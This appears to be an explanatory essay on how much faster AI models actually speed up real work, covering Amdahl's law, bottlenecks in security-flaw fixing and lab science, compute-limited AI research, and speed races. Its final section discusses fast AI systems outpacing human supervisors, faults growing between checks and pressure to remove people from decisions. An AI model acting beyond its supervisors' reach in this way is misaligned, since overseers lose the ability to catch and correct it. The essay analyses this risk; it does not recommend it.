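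Using a better model can also cost less than giving a weaker one more computation. On the 60 competition problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one answer per problem, at about five cents per problem. With three answers and a judging step, it solved 52 at 18 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one answer, at ten cents per problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, about half as high, the three-answer method would have cost slightly less than Opus but still solved fewer problems.

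Wang and colleagues used an automatic scorer to compare teams running on Qwen3.8-27B, a cheaper model, with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at the same total price. The teams won on four of eight tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol got nearly the same score every time, so running it again added little, but the teams' scores varied enough that the best of several was much better than the average.

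## When the rest of the task sets the pace

Few tasks consist only of thinking. An agent that repairs a program has to run tests, a drug designer has to wait for the laboratory, and someone usually reads the result before anyone acts on it. Amdahl's law, which limits how much a whole job gains from speeding up one part, applies to these stages as well.

### An hour of office work on a faster model

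In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, a service that runs its model GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), Ultrafast generates up to 750 tokens per second and runs up to 14 times faster than the company's Standard service.

Cerebras timed whole tasks from a sample of GDPval, a test made up of office work such as legal, financial and engineering documents (*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, 2026). The model worked inside OpenAI's agent program Codex at a medium reasoning setting. It finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast on Ultrafast as the same model did on the standard service.

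If s is the share of the original time that Ultrafast doesn't shorten, Amdahl's law gives:

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ 14) = 5.6, so s ≈ 0.115

On these numbers, the model writes for 53 minutes of an hour-long task, and everything else, such as running tools, takes 7 minutes. Ultrafast cuts the writing time to less than 4 minutes, so the whole task takes just under 11. Everything else then takes up about two-thirds of the time, and the task would still take almost 7 minutes with an infinitely fast model.

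The true fixed share is probably smaller, because 14 times is the maximum speedup in writing. If the model wrote only seven times faster on average during the test, the fixed share was about 4%, and an infinitely fast model could finish 24 times faster than the standard one. The calculation also assumes that the model wrote equally long answers on both services. Cerebras, which sells the chips, ran the test.

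Cerebras also reports a 6.9-fold gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on which the model spends most of its time writing. Cerebras doesn't name the slower system. In a separate test, Ultrafast answered all the questions in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long. The 6.9-fold figure may therefore come from comparing two different models. If so, we can't use it to work out the fixed share.

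These timings cover only the agent's work. Suppose a person then spends an hour checking each hour-long piece of work. Cutting the work itself from 60 minutes to 11 shortens the whole job from 120 minutes to 71, which makes it 1.7 times as fast, and checking's share of the time rises from half to 85%.

Shorter waits can also change how people organise their work. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and the company expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in one workday. If a ten-hour run became 5.6 times faster, it would take 1 hour and 47 minutes. Researchers who spent half an hour reading each set of results could then complete three rounds in an eight-hour workday, instead of one a day.

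Sandberg's 2018 paper on fast computing gives examples in which speed matters mainly up to a threshold. A car's safety system has to decide whether to inflate the airbag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Dedicated electronics could do that in the early 1970s, and faster computers have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated.

### Finding software flaws and fixing them

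Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for each stage of the process. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
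| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic calls this human work the rate-limiting step. It also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review, but about 28,000 had still gone through neither route. A model that found flaws ten times as fast would mostly make this queue longer.

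Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of some of the individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. The ledger shows fewer fixes than the table, perhaps because it reveals a flaw's details only after a waiting period.

Delay creates extra work. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity shows that between 8 September and 2 November, Claude's findings rose by 11,813 and the fixes in the ledger by 15. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaw.

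In October Anthropic introduced a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves, which moves much of the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws, and still had nine to assess.

Some companies have also started fixing flaws faster. Techzine reports that business customers of Claude Security, another Anthropic product, used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. According to Anthropic, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. These companies probably moved faster because they have paid staff and control their own code. Open-source fixes are therefore slow partly because of a shortage of people, which money or better checking tools could reduce.

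### An enzyme system found in 21 hours

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists at the company had asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and chose the 20 most compelling. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Much of the speed came from running agents in parallel, since one agent would have needed about 2.3 years to work the same number of hours.

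One AI agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a row of units, each about 200 DNA letters long, with a partner gene. The structure resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing, but in early October the researchers still didn't know what the new system does.

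Laboratory experiments will still have to test what a search finds. Suppose the search would take an expert two months and the experiments take a year. Cutting the search to one day shortens the project from 14 months to about 12, making it only about 1.2 times as fast. Gustavo Sudre, a professor of neuroimaging and AI at King's College London, said that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

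The amount of human work that preceded the 21 hours is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished findings with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took the work. He thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than the announcement suggested. If so, the 21 hours leave out some of the thinking.

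The gain is much larger where design takes up most of a project. A binder is a small protein that latches onto a target, as many drugs do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, designing one from scratch has historically taken months, and testing it still takes weeks regardless of the software used. If the design takes 13 weeks and the tests take three, a model that designs binders almost instantly makes the project about five times as fast.

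### Can thinking replace experiments?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his essay *Thinkism*, published in late 2008, he disputes a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories and two days later receives the proteins for a tiny machine that can build others. Kelly expected "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appeared.

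Kelly argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing research, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster thinker can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Simulations can run faster than the real thing, but scientists still have to check them against it. Kelly did expect AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, but he rejected the idea of instant results. In a later essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he added that imagination and persistence often matter more than intelligence.

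Protein folding has since provided a partial test. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins by computation, much as the scenario imagined, and its predictions can replace many new experiments. But it can do this because DeepMind trained it on data from experiments that scientists had carried out over decades.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that better thinkers need less data. The ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, yet the first known flight was in 1783. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 42 pixels. The balloon is good evidence that people can have all the materials for an invention and still lack the idea. The portrait is weaker evidence, because the participants had presumably seen many pictures of Napoleon and so were using far more data than the 42 pixels.

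The reply also lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose more useful ones. Adaptyv, one of the two companies that tested Claude's binders, says its automated equipment already runs the same experiments many times faster than people working by hand.

How far this can go depends on how many experiments need the results of earlier ones:

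shortest possible time = number of rounds × time per round

A thousand one-week experiments take 19 years one after another, but only ten weeks if a laboratory can run 100 at a time. A better thinker might need fewer experiments, and *Think Twice* imagines one that learns as much from ten as others do from a thousand. But a study of whether a drug makes mice live longer has to last about as long as mice live, roughly two years. Researchers could look for an earlier sign, such as a change in the blood, but they would first have to show that it predicts lifespan, which takes at least one long study.

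Kelly is therefore right that some results can't be instant, but his argument doesn't determine how much sooner they could arrive. A field that now spends 20 years on ten two-year rounds could finish in four years if better thinkers needed only two rounds.

### When computing power limits research

Most experiments in AI research are programs, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. But those experiments need computing power, and researchers who think faster don't automatically get more of it. They can design smaller experiments or write more efficient code, so the gain from faster thinking depends mainly on how far good thinking can substitute for computing power.

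Economists have a standard formula for such trade-offs, the constant-elasticity production function. With thinking and computing power given equal weight, it becomes:

research speed = (½ × Tʳ + ½ × Cʳ)^(1/r)

T is the amount of thinking and C is the computing power for experiments, both relative to today's levels. r determines the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − r), which measures how easily thinking and computing power can replace each other. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of T × C. The table keeps C fixed and increases T.

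| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | None |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | None |

The top row shows Amdahl's law for a job in which half the time can't be shortened. If the elasticity is below 1, a lack of computing power eventually limits how fast progress can get, however much thinking there is, but at 1 or above there is no such limit.

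The four rows differ by a factor of only 2.4 with ten times the thinking, but by a factor of 133 with a thousand times. Measurements of modest speed-ups would therefore have to be very precise to predict the effect of large ones. The elasticity is also hard to estimate from the past, because AI companies have generally added staff and computing power at the same time. And it could change if AI systems thought of kinds of experiments that people had not.

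A bottleneck also changes the argument, quoted by Hutter, that AI research could double its own speed in two years, then one year, then six months. Suppose a tenth of the first two years, or 2.4 months, goes into experiments that never get faster. The doublings then take 24, 13.2, 7.8 and 5.1 months, with later ones approaching 2.4 months, so the speed eventually doubles almost five times a year.

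If each doubling instead takes twice as much experimental time as the one before, the first five doublings take 24, 15.6, 15, 21.9 and 39.8 months. Progress speeds up at first and then slows down, although the thinking keeps getting faster. Forecasting AI research therefore requires knowing both how much of the work is experiments today and whether further progress will require more of them.

Limited computing power can even make it sensible to delay starting a long computation. Sandberg cites a calculation by Gottbrath and others, which applies when computers improve quickly compared with the length of the job. For example, if computers double in speed every two years, someone with a ten-year computation can wait four years, buy a computer four times as fast, and finish after a total of six and a half years instead of ten.

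### Contests that the faster side wins

In some contests, a small lead in speed matters far more than it would in research. Suppose 1,000 shares are on sale for $100.00 each when news arrives that makes them worth $100.10 each. The first trader to react can buy them all and gain $100. A trader who reacts a thousandth of a second later gets nothing, even with a better understanding of the news. The seller loses $100 by being too slow to withdraw the offer.

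Delays in automated trading fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds in 2010. Sandberg cites estimates that a lead of one millisecond could be worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Some of this speed helps everyone, because it makes shares easier to trade and prices more informative. But traders also spend money just to get ahead of one another in the queue, where one trader's gain is another's loss.

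In StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, speed can make up for weaker strategy. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that could win with superhuman control of individual units. Researchers try to limit the speed of such programs so that they have to win by better planning, but opponents outside games needn't accept such limits. The essay argues that speed, precision and intelligence can partly replace one another in any control task, so a somewhat smarter controller can also make up for a lot of lost speed.

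Competition for speed can make decisions worse. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a message on Twitter recalling the Yom Kippur War from 40 years earlier, and oil prices jumped. Traders who stopped to check the message would have reacted too late, and once prices were moving, acting only on true information was no longer profitable. Sandberg sees a similar danger when several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a reason to do less safety work if that work slows it down, and according to research he cites, the risk rises when the teams know each other's progress.

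### Time compression and human supervision

Sandberg uses "time compression" to mean reducing the time a computation takes. This causes problems because other parts of the world, including the people who are supposed to supervise the machines, don't speed up too. Sandberg calls the difference in speed between a process and whatever controls it a "cybernetic gap".

A controller can keep a process stable if it reacts fast enough, but reacting too late can make things worse, as when someone steering a boat turns the rudder too far and then too far back. Faults can also grow much larger between checks when a system speeds up and its supervisor doesn't. Suppose a fault doubles every hour and a supervisor checks once an hour, so the fault only doubles between checks. If the system runs ten times faster, the fault doubles every six minutes and grows about a thousandfold before the next check.

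Supervisors can also lose control when the parts of a system work properly on their own but interact badly, or when the parts can't coordinate in time. Sandberg compares this to an empire in which a province can rebel and build an army before troops from the capital arrive. Empires dealt with the problem by giving local governors more power. Similarly, a fast computer system can let an automatic controller act on the spot, but people then have to trust that controller to do what they want.

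Stock exchanges already use such controllers. Circuit breakers halt trading automatically under conditions that people have chosen in advance, such as an unusual price movement. A badly chosen condition stops harmless trading or misses a new kind of crisis, and having a circuit breaker may make people feel safer than they are.

Speed also creates pressure to remove people from decisions. As drones get faster, the human pilot becomes the slowest part of the system and limits its performance most. But moral judgement takes time, and the pilot gets the blame for both slow reactions and bad decisions. Fast systems similarly have a reason to deal mostly with other fast systems, because the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange.

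Faster computing doesn't always make a good decision possible sooner, because the necessary information may not have arrived. A light sensor that takes readings a thousand times as often collects a thousandth as much light for each one, so random noise can hide the signal. A machine that acts as fast as it can is then partly guessing, and it may decide better if it waits for more data.

Sometimes events leave too little time for careful thought. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is barely enough time for the two governments to talk on the phone. A missile between Islamabad and Delhi takes only about five minutes. Sandberg notes that in such cases people may still be able to carry out plans they made beforehand.
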